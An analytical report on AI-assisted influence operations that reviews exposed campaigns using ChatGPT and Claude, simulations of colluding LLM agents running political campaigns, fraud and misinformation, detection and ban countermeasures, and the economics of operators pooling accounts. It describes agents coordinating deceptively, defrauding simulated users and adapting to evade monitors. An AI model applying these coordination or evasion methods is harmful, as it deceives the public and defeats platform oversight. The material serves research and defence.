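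In August 2026, X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. About 200 of them had posted in ways that could manipulate debate over American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). These posts argued, for instance, that data centres were raising household electricity bills, and some included cartoons of operators getting rich.

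X suspended accounts that broke its rules, but TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that the company gave no figures for reach or details of the link to China, and did not explain what the other accounts were doing. X did not say that AI ran any of the accounts.

AI's role is clearer in a similar campaign that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had exposed two months earlier. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users who probably worked from China. One group asked for short comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity costs. A set of probably fake accounts then posted them on X with links to real news stories. The group also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across platforms. People chose the arguments and planned how to build credible accounts,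 keep backups and avoid detection. OpenAI believes they worked for a private company with provincial government clients.

The second group criticised American tariffs and technology policy. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The group told ChatGPT to draw cartoons of President Trump but to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its accounts were linked to others that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen, though OpenAI's models had not written those claims. OpenAI could not identify the institution behind the group.

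OpenAI did not say how many accounts either campaign used, and it found no meaningful spread beyond those accounts. The company is not neutral, because one campaign attacked it and the other opposed the data centres its industry relies on. However, its admission that both campaigns largely failed makes its report more credible. The campaigns closely resemble X's bot farm, but nobody has shown that the same people ran the campaigns and the bot farm.

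ChatGPT played an even smaller part in a Russian campaign that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank based in Israel that published an index of national sovereignty favourable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT wrote promotional posts for five platforms and replies to real users on one of them, Substack. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, the operators had copied 34 from other sites.

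The posts typically received few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three because it found some signs of a real audience. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation the same category without finding such an audience, so the two companies' ratings are not directly comparable. OpenAI thought the ChatGPT users were very likely in Russia but could not determine their relationship to several people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute.

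In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that bots in another Russian operation were inflating the view counts of false posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the American midterm elections. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes the story's description of AI-made clips in which actors and musicians, including Robert De Niro and Cher, seemed to attack Democrats. The clips began appearing on X in early September, and some urged viewers to join a campaign under the hashtag #AllDemocratsAreCriminals.

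AI made the videos. Bots inflated the view counts, which an ordinary script can do, and there is no sign that a language model directed them. The inflated counts make the real audience hard to measure. Social media analysts linked the clips to Matryoshka, a Russian state-backed operation, according to BFM.ru's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the story. Their attribution is an outside assessment, made without the kind of account records that an AI company can examine.

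### Is the threat overstated?

AI has clearly made campaigns cheaper to produce, but there is much less evidence that it makes them more effective. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether those campaigns change public opinion.

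Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, is more sceptical about influence operations in general. On a Lawfare podcast about Russian imitations of newspaper websites, he described a feedback loop in which "collective fear" of influence operations helps draw more players into the business. He was not talking about AI swarms, and published criticism specifically of the swarm argument is hard to find.

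Tests of one recent model also suggest that full automation was still difficult. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises an evaluation in which Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview two simulated campaigns to run. The model did better than its predecessors but needed substantial human direction for most steps, and it could not manage a network of personas effectively on its own. With its safety training in place, it refused both tasks from the start. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so these results may understate what is now possible.

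The known cases are also a skewed sample, because AI companies can see how people use the companies' own models but not what an operator does with a privately run one. OpenAI reports that one Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises using Chinese models with downloadable weights, which operators can run privately. Operators can also divide work between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one. AI companies could therefore be least likely to find the most capable operations.

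Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, suggest what the exposed campaigns may leave out. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that the company seems to have used generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. A Lawfare podcast describes its "Smart Propaganda System", which collected millions of data points a day, built psychological profiles and generated personas. This system sounds closer to the swarm in *Science* than most exposed campaigns do. But internal documents can describe plans as well as working systems, and these reports do not establish how many people the personas reached.

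Outside researchers have trouble filling the gap. In *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, DiResta (2026) examined whether Ukrainian strikes on Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. She concluded that the evidence did not show this, and that shrinking access to platforms' data made such claims harder to check.

### Which properties of a swarm have appeared

Operating across several platforms is the best-documented of the five properties. The 2025 operation used X and Facebook, and many of the later ones used more platforms. Investigators have also seen coordinated accounts post varied content, but the coordination came from operators, schedules and shared instructions. No public case shows a large group of agents negotiating its own plan, as some agents do in simulations.

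Operations have also used lasting identities, as when Claude kept personas consistent in 2025. There is less evidence of memory. The MEK-linked agent had long-term files, but these mostly held instructions for the people and workspaces that shared the agent, and it is not clear that each fake account had its own memory.

Only parts of campaigns have run with minimal human oversight. The Bangladeshi program produced stories largely unattended, and Claude chose individual reactions for the accounts in 2025, but people still set the goals and built the systems.

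Real-time adaptation has the least evidence behind it. In the 2025 operation, Claude responded to other users' posts, and the agent posing as an Iranian activist replied to people in real time. Neither case shows a network measuring which messages worked and changing its tactics in response, the ability that would most help a swarm exploit a ranking system. The 2025 operation comes closest to the full definition, but no publicly documented operation has clearly had all five properties.

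## What makes language-model agents coordinate, and how well do they do it?

People planned the known operations, so most of the evidence on how agents coordinate among themselves comes from simulations. Every account in a simulation is a program, which lets researchers change one condition at a time. They have mainly studied what the agents know about one another, how many there are and whether one of them leads.

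In all the main studies, the researchers gave the agents a shared goal at the start. The simulations therefore test how well agents work together towards that goal, not whether they would begin to collude unprompted.

### What the agents know about one another

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 50 agents on a network modelled on X. Ten agents ran a political campaign, with prompts telling them to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that no other agent knew at the start. The other 40 were organic agents, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the time of the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 leaned towards the campaign's views and half leaned against them. All 50 agents used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B model. The researchers ran the simulation three times in each of three settings, for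 50 steps each time.

In the shared-goal setting, each campaign agent knew only the aim, not who else was pursuing it. In the known-teammates setting, the prompt also named the other nine agents. In the voting setting, agents knew their teammates and entered a private channel every five steps, where they saw how their recent posts had performed. Each agent proposed three recommendations. A separate orchestrator agent merged the recommendations, ranked them by how often they recurred and sent the top five back to the group.

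| Measure | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Voting | Organic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts aimed at teammates | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of comments aimed at teammates | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.65 | – |
| Network density | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Co-repost similarity | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | – |
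| Organic agents' reposts per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Network density is the share of possible links between campaign agents that formed through comments and reposts. Co-repost similarity measures how much two agents' reposts overlap, and researchers also use it to detect real operations. The hashtag figures cover everyone's posts, including the campaign's own.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents who only know their teammates coordinate nearly as well as agents who deliberate. Knowing their teammates accounted for the whole gain in network density between the shared-goal setting and the voting setting, and slightly more than the whole gain in reposts aimed at teammates. But it accounted for only 43% of the gain in co-repost similarity and 42% of the gain for the hashtag. These results support the conclusion for whom the agents interacted with, but for what they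 spread, voting added at least as much as knowing their teammates did. A campaign that wants a hashtag to trend depends on what its accounts spread.

Even the strong half of the claim may partly reflect a ceiling. Ten agents can form only 90 one-way links, and a density of 0.89 means that about 80 of them existed, so voting had little room to increase the density. The hashtag figures varied widely across the three shared-goal runs, with a standard deviation of 0.19 around the average of 0.42. The researchers did not test these differences for significance because three runs are too few.

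It is also unclear whether the names alone made the difference. According to the main text, no setting gave the agents explicit guidelines for coordinating, but according to the appendix, the known-teammates prompt added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the researchers added both names and instructions, and agents that reposted their teammates may simply have been following those instructions.

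The agents were also not fully autonomous. According to the appendix, a random draw decided whether an agent posted, reposted, commented or followed, and the model supplied the content. The model presumably still chose which post to share, and knowing the agent's teammates affected that choice. But the agents could not have learned to post in a burst, the tactic that worked well in Turkey.

Better coordination brought the campaign more reposts from organic agents but not a broader audience. Comments per campaign post stayed at about 0.33 in all three settings, and the diversity of the accounts that responded did not change significantly. Most of the early support came from agents that already leaned toward the campaign's position. More than 80% of these agents had used the hashtag by the time they had seen ten campaign posts.

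In the voting setting, the agents kept using the same few strategies, such as boosting posts that were already doing well and repeating shared phrases. Orlando and colleagues point out that real operations do the same. Llama's training data probably included many descriptions of real operations, so the agents may have reproduced known strategies rather than discovered them.

### How much comes from the shared model and prompt

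Most of the coordination was present before the agents knew they had teammates. When they had only a shared goal, 82% of their reposts were of teammates' posts. Random reposting would have produced about 18%, because nine of the 49 other accounts belonged to the campaign.

The hashtag probably explains much of this. Every campaign agent had instructions to spread it, and only campaign agents knew it at first, so early posts containing it came from teammates. An agent could therefore end up reposting its teammates without a list of their names.

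The similarity of the posts has much the same explanation. The organic agents ran on the same model and scored about 0.62, so the model alone cannot account for the campaign's 0.89. The rest came from the campaign prompt, which gave all ten agents the same candidate, hashtag and aim. Knowing their teammates added 0.01, and voting added another 0.01. Both increases are statistically significant, but the test compared many pairs of posts, and posts by the same ten agents are not independent.

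The comparison with organic agents is also confounded, because those agents had varied profiles and half of them disagreed with the campaign. Their posts would have differed more even without any coordination among the campaign agents. A better control would be ten agents with identical opinions and no campaign. Running the ten campaign agents on several models would show how much the shared model contributes. Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that using a single model is a limitation.

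Agents can also grow more alike just by reading the same feed. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) describes a test in which agents voted on one another's posts and the votes shaped what they saw next. According to the title, the feed made their wording converge.

Much of what looks like teamwork in these results is ten agents separately carrying out the operator's plan. Two agents that separately follow the same instructions are not responding to each other. Their similarity is still real, and it could help investigators find them, because someone who runs a hundred agents would probably use one model and one prompt.

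### What a private channel adds

Talking in private made a much bigger difference in a simulation of fraud. In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) placed ten malicious agents among 100 organic ones on a network with public posts and private messages. The malicious agents were told to get as many people as possible to send them money. The simulation drew on 28 kinds of fraud, from fake lotteries to romance scams.

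Malicious agents running on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, defrauded 41% of the organic agents when they could message one another privately and 17% when they could not. The share of private conversations that ended in fraud was 60.2% with private messaging between accomplices and 35.0% without it.

The difference in tasks may explain why deliberation had only a small effect in the political campaign. Agents can repost a teammate's hashtag without discussing it, while accomplices in a fraud can divide up its stages, with one approaching a victim and another vouching for the first. DeepSeek-R1 may also make better use of conversation than Llama does.

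Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a closely related experiment. All the malicious agents had the same goal, but each could choose to work alone or with accomplices. The lab rated the other six risks in its report, such as self-replication, but not collusion, because in its view collusion depends on the whole system and can't be rated from a model's capability alone.

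The fraud study by Ren and colleagues also tries to measure how much the agents colluded. At least one accomplice commented on about 15% of the posts by DeepSeek-R1 agents, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the same reasoning training. When the malicious agents ran on R1, two or more of them privately contacted 41% of the organic agents, compared with 6% when they ran on V3. The researchers read these results as a sign that R1's agents colluded more.

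The private figures do not support that reading well. R1's agents contacted far more people, reaching 75% of the organic agents against V3's 16%, and the more people they contact, the more often two of them will pick the same person by accident. If ten agents choose targets independently, and each is equally likely to contact any organic agent, the chance that a given organic agent hears from at least two of them is

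$$1-(1-q)^{10}-10q(1-q)^9$$

where $q$ is the chance that one malicious agent contacts that person. The 75% reached by R1 implies a $q$ of about 0.13 and an accidental overlap of 38%, close to the 41% observed. For V3, $q$ is about 0.017 and the expected overlap about 1%, well below the observed 6%. By this test, the overlap is suspicious only for V3, and even there some people may have attracted more messages because they were more visible. The experiment with and without the private channel is much better evidence that collusion helped.

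For V3, the paper reports fraud rates of 11%, 12%, 15% and 18% in what appear to be similar groups of ten and 100, although some runs may have lasted longer than others. A difference of a few percentage points in this study could therefore be noise, but the gap between 17% and 41% is less likely to be.

### How many agents there are

Ren and colleagues studied group size in an earlier simulation. In the standard setup, 100 malicious agents spread false news among 900 organic agents, and each experiment was run ten times. They measured success only by how organic agents reacted, so the malicious agents could not raise their score by liking their own group's posts. Most agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a very small model.

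The paper gives two accounts of what happens as the group grows. According to the introduction, adding a single malicious agent reduces the spread of misinformation, while more than ten increase it significantly. The researchers call this a "phase transition", a term from physics for an abrupt change such as freezing. The results section instead describes a steady rise in likes, comments and reposts as the number of malicious agents goes from one to 100, with each extra agent adding less towards the end.

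The steady rise and the supposed drop could both be true, because the drop lies between zero agents and one, and the results start at one. But the paper reports evidence only for the rise, not for the drop or for a turning point at ten. The appendix covers a second model and the effect of removing shared notes, but does not return to the single agent.

The researchers compared one very busy agent with many quiet ones, keeping total activity constant. They suggest that the crowd does more harm because it behaves more diversely, while a lone agent keeps promoting the content it prefers.

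A simpler explanation is how many accounts the malicious ones could reach. Any two accounts in this network had a 10% chance of being linked at the start, so one malicious account was linked to about 10% of the others, ten to 65% between them, and fifty to more than 99%. Those percentages rise quickly and then flatten, much like the curve in the results, even if the agents ignore one another. The recommendation system also showed agents some posts from accounts they did not follow, so links were not the only way to reach them.

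*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* tested whether using more accounts helps an attack when reach stays the same. A single account posted the hostile messages in one version of the attack, and four accounts posted them in another. Both versions delivered exactly the same number of views to the same organic agents, and the four accounts had no reliable advantage. This suggests that much of the benefit of extra accounts comes from being seen more often, although a much larger group, such as a hundred accounts, might still persuade in a way that one cannot.

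When the fraud study used ten times as many agents on both sides (100 malicious and 1,000 organic), fraud spread more slowly at first. By step 50, the larger society had lost 7.4% of its members to fraud and the smaller one 13.0%. By step 100, the gap had narrowed, with losses of 16.5% and 18.0%.

They also kept the number of malicious agents at ten and increased only the number of organic agents. The share of organic agents defrauded fell from 12.0% of 100 (12 victims) to 7.5% of 200 (15 victims) and 1.4% of 500 (7 victims). Measured by the number of victims, the group did not become less effective when the organic population doubled to 200, but it did at 500.

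Group size may also matter when nobody assigns the agents a goal. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites research in which interacting agents settled on shared conventions by themselves, and group size played a critical role. This is a form of unprompted coordination, but agreeing on a convention is very different from agreeing to deceive people.

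### Whether one agent leads

The misinformation study also compared groups with and without a leader. The leaderless groups got more likes, reposts and approving comments from organic agents. In a simulated online shop, leaderless groups of colluding buyers and sellers also made more sales and higher profits. The social media result held when the researchers replaced Qwen with Llama 3.1 8B, another very small model. Ren and colleagues explain that agents under a leader all began to behave alike, while leaderless agents tried more approaches.

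This result may depend on the study's setup. The leader was apparently a 7-billion-parameter model too, and it had to follow the whole group's progress, decide which topics needed help and write orders. A leader that does this poorly can easily be worse than none. It also had few agents to direct at a time, because on average only two of the 100 malicious agents were active at any step. The study cannot rule out that a stronger model would lead well.

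The leaderless agents also received information about their group through their prompts, which included how many partners they had, how the group's posts were doing, and lessons other members had written down. When the researchers removed the shared lessons, the group did less harm. Because the study compared agents that took orders with agents that shared notes, it provides little evidence about groups whose members never communicate.

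Some central organisation helped in the political campaign, where co-repost similarity and use of the hashtag were highest when the orchestrator merged the agents' proposals. This is compatible with the finding of the misinformation study, because the orchestrator gave the agents back their own ideas and let each one apply them, while the leader in the misinformation study assigned tasks.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated campaigns on a much larger scale, with 1,000 campaign agents and 10,000 organic ones, all running on Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model from Google. Throughout each campaign, a manager reviews progress and sends private guidance to the campaign agents, but it never posts, and the agents choose their own posts. The campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the audience to amplifying and adapting its messages. Several of the researchers also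 wrote the *Science* article about swarms.

The researchers tested two campaign designs. One tried to increase trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other tried to reduce trust in public institutions. They ran each design 13 times and paired each run with an otherwise identical one that had no campaign agents or manager. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaigns moved average opinion in the intended direction by 0.130 points for Russia, 0.132 for insects and 0.336 for institutions. All three effects were statistically significant.

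These numbers mean less than they seem to, because the researchers wrote the rule by which opinions change. Each time an organic agent sees a relevant post, its opinion moves by

$$\Delta = p\,\tau\,u\,r\,\lambda\,d\,\gamma$$

Here, $p$ is how persuasive a language model judges the post to be, $\tau$ is the agent's trust in the source, $u$ is a weight for that agent, and $r$ is a weight that shrinks with repetition. The post's direction is $d$, the judging model's confidence is $\gamma$, and $\lambda$ is a rate that the researchers choose for each topic. Doubling $\lambda$ would double the effect of every post until opinions reach the end of the scale. The rule itself ensures that a campaign will nearly always move the organic agents who see it. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

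The measure closest to a trend is the share of organic agents' posts that discussed the campaign's topic. By the end, it was 42.6% for public institutions, 2.9% for Russia and 1.0% for eating insects. People, and models imitating them, talk about public institutions even without a campaign. The researchers did not measure the share of posts on the topic in the runs without a campaign, so we can't tell how much of the discussion the campaign caused.

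The researchers did not run the campaign without a manager, so their results do not show whether the manager helped. A further run with 10,000 campaign agents and 100,000 organic ones showed that the software works at that size, but the researchers do not use it as evidence of a campaign's effect.

### Which models coordinate well

In the fraud study, the choice of model mattered more than most of the conditions the researchers varied. For five of the models, the researchers had another language model read samples of the agents' behaviour and mark common failures.

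| Malicious agents' model | Organic agents defrauded | Samples with repeated steps | Samples that strayed from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 9% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 52% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 70% | 30% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2% | 87% | 61% |

The weaker models mostly failed by repeating steps they had finished, not recognizing when to stop, or wandering off the task. Each model had only 20 to 33 samples, and a score in the appendix implies 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 instead of 17%, so the ranking matters more than the exact values.

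Qwen-2.5-72B's agents defrauded hardly anyone, even though they published more posts than DeepSeek-R1's agents (534 to 396). R1's agents wrote far more comments (1,548 to 113), which the researchers think helped because comments kept bringing old posts back into the recommendation system.

General ability did not fully explain the results. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest overall capability score of the models tested but defrauded only 6% of the organic agents. Safety training does not seem to be the reason, because almost none of the models refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the researchers call the most conservative, refused in 0.3% of cases. The exception was Llama 3.1 405B, which often took no action.

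The model running the organic agents mattered just as much. Against malicious agents running on DeepSeek-V3, organic agents lost money in 11% of cases when they ran on Qwen-2.5-32B, 4% on the larger Qwen-2.5-72B, and 1% on DeepSeek-V3. If models improve on both sides, fraud could become either more or less common.

### How well warnings and bans work

Ren and colleagues tried three countermeasures in the misinformation study: giving organic agents general advice on spotting false news, putting warnings on every malicious post from the halfway point, and periodically banning accounts that GPT-4 judged to be spreading misinformation. Warnings worked best. After they appeared, misinformation spread more slowly, and in the shop, the fraudulent sellers' profits stopped growing. Bans were the second most effective, and advice was the least.

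The warnings had two advantages over real ones. They appeared on every malicious post, which assumes that the platform can recognise them all. The readers were also language models trained to follow instructions, which are less likely than people to ignore a notice advising them not to like, share or comment.

The bans became less effective as the remaining agents adapted. GPT-4's accuracy fell steadily from 94.7% at the second check to 91.3% at the tenth. Only a tenth of the accounts were malicious at the start, so a detector that never flagged anyone would have been right 90% of the time. Recall, the share of malicious accounts that the detector catches, is therefore more informative than accuracy, and the researchers report that it fell too.

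After a ban, the researchers prompted the remaining agents to adapt by showing them which accounts had been removed and telling them to avoid similar behaviour. The agents then published more new posts and worded them more carefully. The experiment shows that even a very small model can change its behaviour in response to enforcement when prompted to do so.

Bans reduced fraud more than warnings did. When the malicious agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, bans cut the share of organic agents defrauded from 15% to 3%, while warnings cut it to 10%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share fell from 10% to 2% with bans and to 8% with warnings. The monitor, another language model, caught about 75% of V3's malicious agents and wrongly banned no one. In a test where surviving agents could learn from each of five rounds of bans, the share it caught fell from roughly 90% to 75%, and it again raised no false alarms.

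The fraud study by Ren and colleagues also reports that warnings made V3 more persuasive in private, with the share of successful conversations rising from 45.8% to 50.0%. The researchers call this a dangerous signal, but it may not be one, because the percentages probably come from very few conversations. For example, 11 successes in 24 conversations would give 45.8%, and 10 in 20 would give 50.0%.

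Organic agents could also protect one another. When the researchers encouraged all of them to report fraud and warn others, the share that were defrauded fell from 15% to 2%. Encouraging only half of them worked nearly as well.

Both detectors examined accounts one at a time for false news or signs of fraud, and neither checked for coordination. An account that only promotes a hashtag about a real politician might post nothing false and ask nobody for money, so these detectors would have little evidence for flagging it.

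### What simulations with small models cannot show

Researchers use small models largely because simulations take so much computing time. Even with 50 agents, one step of the political campaign simulation took about an hour, so nine runs of 50 steps would take about 450 hours. That helps explain why the simulation was run only three times per setting, and why the misinformation study, which had 1,000 agents, used a model one-tenth the size.

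A small model can show that something is possible, but its failures are weak evidence about stronger models. If a 7-billion-parameter leader makes a group perform worse, a more capable leader may not. The fraud study shows the risk of generalising, since its result ranged from 2% to 41% depending on the model. All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and today's are considerably more capable.

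The simulated audience also consists of language models, so using stronger malicious agents would still not show how people would respond. These models read whatever the simulator shows them, have no friends to ask, and tend to go along with what they read. In the political campaign, organic agents adopted a stranger's hashtag after a handful of posts, and there is no reason to expect people to do so at the same rate.

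The malicious groups were also unrealistically large compared with the public. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the population in the political simulation and about a tenth in most of the others. On a real platform, even several thousand bots would be a tiny minority. In the fraud study, the rate of fraud fell to 1.4% when the malicious share was reduced to about 2%.

None of the groups was a federation, so no agent had a reason to cheat its partners or leave. The agents also met only accounts that researchers had configured, whereas agents on live networks meet other accounts too.

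The biggest gap is that none of these studies measured whether a campaign got a topic onto a trend list, or how many agents that would take. In the political simulation, half of each agent's feed came from accounts it followed and the other half was random. Popular posts received no boost, so when the ten agents reposted one another, more of their followers would have seen the posts, but the posts would not have ranked higher. The misinformation and fraud studies ranked posts by interests, age and author.

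## When do separate operators join forces?

The researchers gave every simulated agent in a group the same goal, so the agents had no reason to cheat one another. Separate operators do, because each pays for its own accounts and may lose them if the platform notices. So an operator will lend its accounts to someone else's campaign only if it expects something in return.

### Why pool accounts at all?

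Suppose a topic needs posts from 500 accounts to reach a trend list, and two operators hold 300 accounts each. Neither can reach the list alone, but their combined 600 accounts are enough. Neither wants to go first, because an operator who posts while the other stays silent exposes all 300 of its accounts without reaching the list. Joining in therefore makes sense for each operator only if it expects the other to join, and a short conversation could be enough to establish that.

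The operators need each other only if they can't easily buy the missing accounts. Jinxue Zhang and colleagues paid 57 dollars for the 1,000 Twitter accounts in their botnet experiments. At that price, the missing 200 would cost about 11 dollars, and few people would negotiate with a rival to save that amount. A partner becomes valuable when usable accounts are scarce, for instance because the platform ignores posts from new accounts with few followers, as X says it does.

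The two operators also have to agree on what to promote. If they have different clients, they can take turns, but the operator whose trend is promoted first might then not help the other.

A second illustration shows when such an exchange can last. In every round, each operator boosts the other's topic. A boost costs the giver $c$ and brings the receiver $b$. An operator values the next round at a fraction $\delta$ of the current one, the round after that at $\delta^2$, and so on. This weight is low if the operator is impatient or doubts that the partnership will survive. Honest exchange is worth

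$$(b-c)(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots)=\frac{b-c}{1-\delta}.$$

A cheat accepts the boost and gives nothing back. It gains $b$ once, and then the partner never helps again. Honesty pays at least as well when

$$\frac{b-c}{1-\delta}\ge b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b-c\ge b-\delta b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\ge\frac{c}{b}.$$

If an operator gives up $c = 1$ by helping and gains $b = 4$ from being helped, the weight on the next round must be at least 0.25. Taking turns leads to the same condition, because the operator whose turn it is to help gives up $c$ now and gains $b$ one round later.

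This requirement is lenient, since patient operators would still do better by being honest even if each round carried a 50% chance that a purge would end the partnership. But meeting it only means that an exchange can last once it has started, and two operators who expect each other to cheat will never start one.

### What pulls partners apart

In the first illustration, the operators have 100 more accounts than they need. Each would rather send 200 and let the other send 300, but if both do this, they send only 400 and the topic misses the list. This free riding gets worse as the number of operators grows. If a hundred operators hold six accounts each, any one of them can stay out without affecting the result, but if 17 do, the topic misses the list.

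Help can also be hard to verify. An operator can see whether its topic trended, but not necessarily which accounts belonged to its partner. Suppose the partner notices cheating with probability $q$ each round. An operator who cheats once gains $b$ and keeps the partnership with probability $1-q$, so the requirement becomes

$$\delta\ge\frac{c}{c+q(b-c)}.$$

With the same cost and benefit, the necessary weight rises from 0.25 to 0.40 if the partner notices only half of the cheating, and to 0.77 if it notices only a tenth. A partner can check comments more easily than anonymous views because comments carry the commenter's name.

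Partners with different slogans compete for the same few places on the list. If they promote both slogans at once, each partner helps a rival move up, which adds to the cost of a boost. If lost visibility raised the cost in the example from 1 to 3, the necessary weight would rise to 0.75. Operators can avoid this competition by taking turns or by working in different countries.

Finally, partners share the risk of exposure. Investigators who catch one operator can look for its partners by checking whose topics its accounts boosted. Suppose each member has a 5% chance of being caught in any round, independently of the others, and one capture ends the exchange for everyone. A pair then has a 90% chance of surviving the round, and a group of ten has a 60% chance. With 28 members, the chance falls below 25%, so members do better by cheating even if everyone is perfectly patient. Larger groups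 are also easier to find.

### How real exchanges enforce reciprocity

*Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (Dutta and Chakraborty, 2020) surveys research on services that sell or trade likes, followers, views and reviews. Customers of the paid services buy engagement from separate suppliers, while in many of the free ones the customers are also the suppliers. According to the survey, colluding users are ordinary people who run their own accounts and mix traded activity with genuine activity, whereas one person controls a set of sockpuppets.

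The main arrangements differ in how they deal with people who take without giving.

| Arrangement | Who operates a member's account | What the member owes | What stops free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement pod | The member | Likes and comments on other members' posts | Software checks the rules and can remove members |
| Credit exchange | The member | Likes, follows or similar actions for other customers | Members without credits receive no help |
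| Collusion network | The service, at least part of the time | Use of the account | The service makes the account contribute |
| Paid market | The supplier operates the boosting accounts | Money | The customer has nothing to reciprocate |

An engagement pod is a group chat whose members agree to like or comment on one another's posts. Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues studied 432 pods for Instagram users on the messaging service Telegram in *The Pod People* (2020). The median pod had 156 members and the largest had 17,301. Half had been active for less than about ten and a half months. Anyone could find the pods through Google. People used an average of nearly three pods each.

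*Influencer Cartels* (Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar, 2024) examined nine Telegram pods with the same organiser and identified 21,068 Instagram users who took part. Before submitting a post, a member had to like at least the previous five submissions and write a meaningful comment on each. This rule solves the problem in the second illustration. Members have to help others before they receive help, so they can't take the help and disappear, and they don't need to trust any particular partner. Each post gets its comments from the next people to submit, so the system works as long as new posts keep arriving.

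Influencers join pods because many advertisers pay smaller influencers according to their past engagement. An influencer with a huge following has less reason to join, since she would promote other members' posts to her large audience and reach only small audiences in return. Some pods therefore required a minimum number of followers, ranging from 1,000 to 100,000.

Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar also explain why influencers help one another too little without a pod. In their model, topics lie on a circle, and $\Delta$ is the angle between two influencers' topics. Promoting someone else's post creates a benefit of $\cos\Delta$, but the promoter receives only a share $\gamma$ of it, which is less than 1. She also bears a cost of $\sin\Delta$, for angles up to 90°, because irrelevant posts annoy her followers. She therefore helps only when

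$$\gamma\cos\Delta\ge\sin\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\le\arctan\gamma<45^\circ.$$

Even without advertising revenue, everyone together would gain from help up to 45°, and a pod can achieve this by making help mutual. But if advertisers pay enough and can't tell relevant engagement from irrelevant, small pods do best by making members engage with everything. This lowers the price of engagement for everyone, and even the pods' own members would prefer fewer pods.

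The data broadly fit this explanation. In the six pods open to any topic, the commenters' interests were hardly closer to the author's than a random user's were. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar estimate that an advertiser who paid the normal price for such engagement got 3–18% of its value, compared with 60–85% in the three pods limited to certain topics.

Pods also seem to bring in outsiders. For 517 users with enough posts to compare, Weerasinghe and colleagues counted comments before and after each user first used a pod, including only posts that a classifier judged had not been submitted to one. On these posts, 70% of users received at least twice as many comments as before. However, the classifier missed 13% of pod posts in testing, and people who join pods may also be trying to grow their audience in other ways. Neither study of pods tested whether pods could get a topic onto a trend list.

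### Networks that borrow accounts

In a collusion network, software uses members' accounts to boost one another. *Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) measured one called Hublaagram, with help from researchers at Facebook, which owns Instagram. Customers gave Hublaagram their Instagram passwords, and it made their accounts like and follow other customers. They received likes and follows in return. Over 90 days in late 2017, 1,008,127 accounts took part, and about half requested help for more than four consecutive days.

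Free riding was difficult because Hublaagram controlled the accounts, but customers could pay 15 dollars once to keep an account out of the network for life and still receive engagement. DeKoven and colleagues found 24,420 accounts that only received engagement and inferred that their owners had paid this fee, for a total of 366,300 dollars. The fee is a rare indication of how much customers would pay to avoid lending an account, although it covers the account's whole lifetime rather than one boost.

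Hublaagram also sold likes. Customers could pay 10 dollars for 2,000 likes on a single photo, or 20 to 70 dollars a month for 250 to 4,000 likes on every new photo. Only about 5% of customers paid for anything, yet DeKoven and colleagues estimate its monthly revenue at nearly 900,000 dollars, not counting the lifetime fees.

Facebook had similar networks. *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* describes how they exploited popular apps with weak security settings to obtain access tokens, which let software act on a user's behalf.

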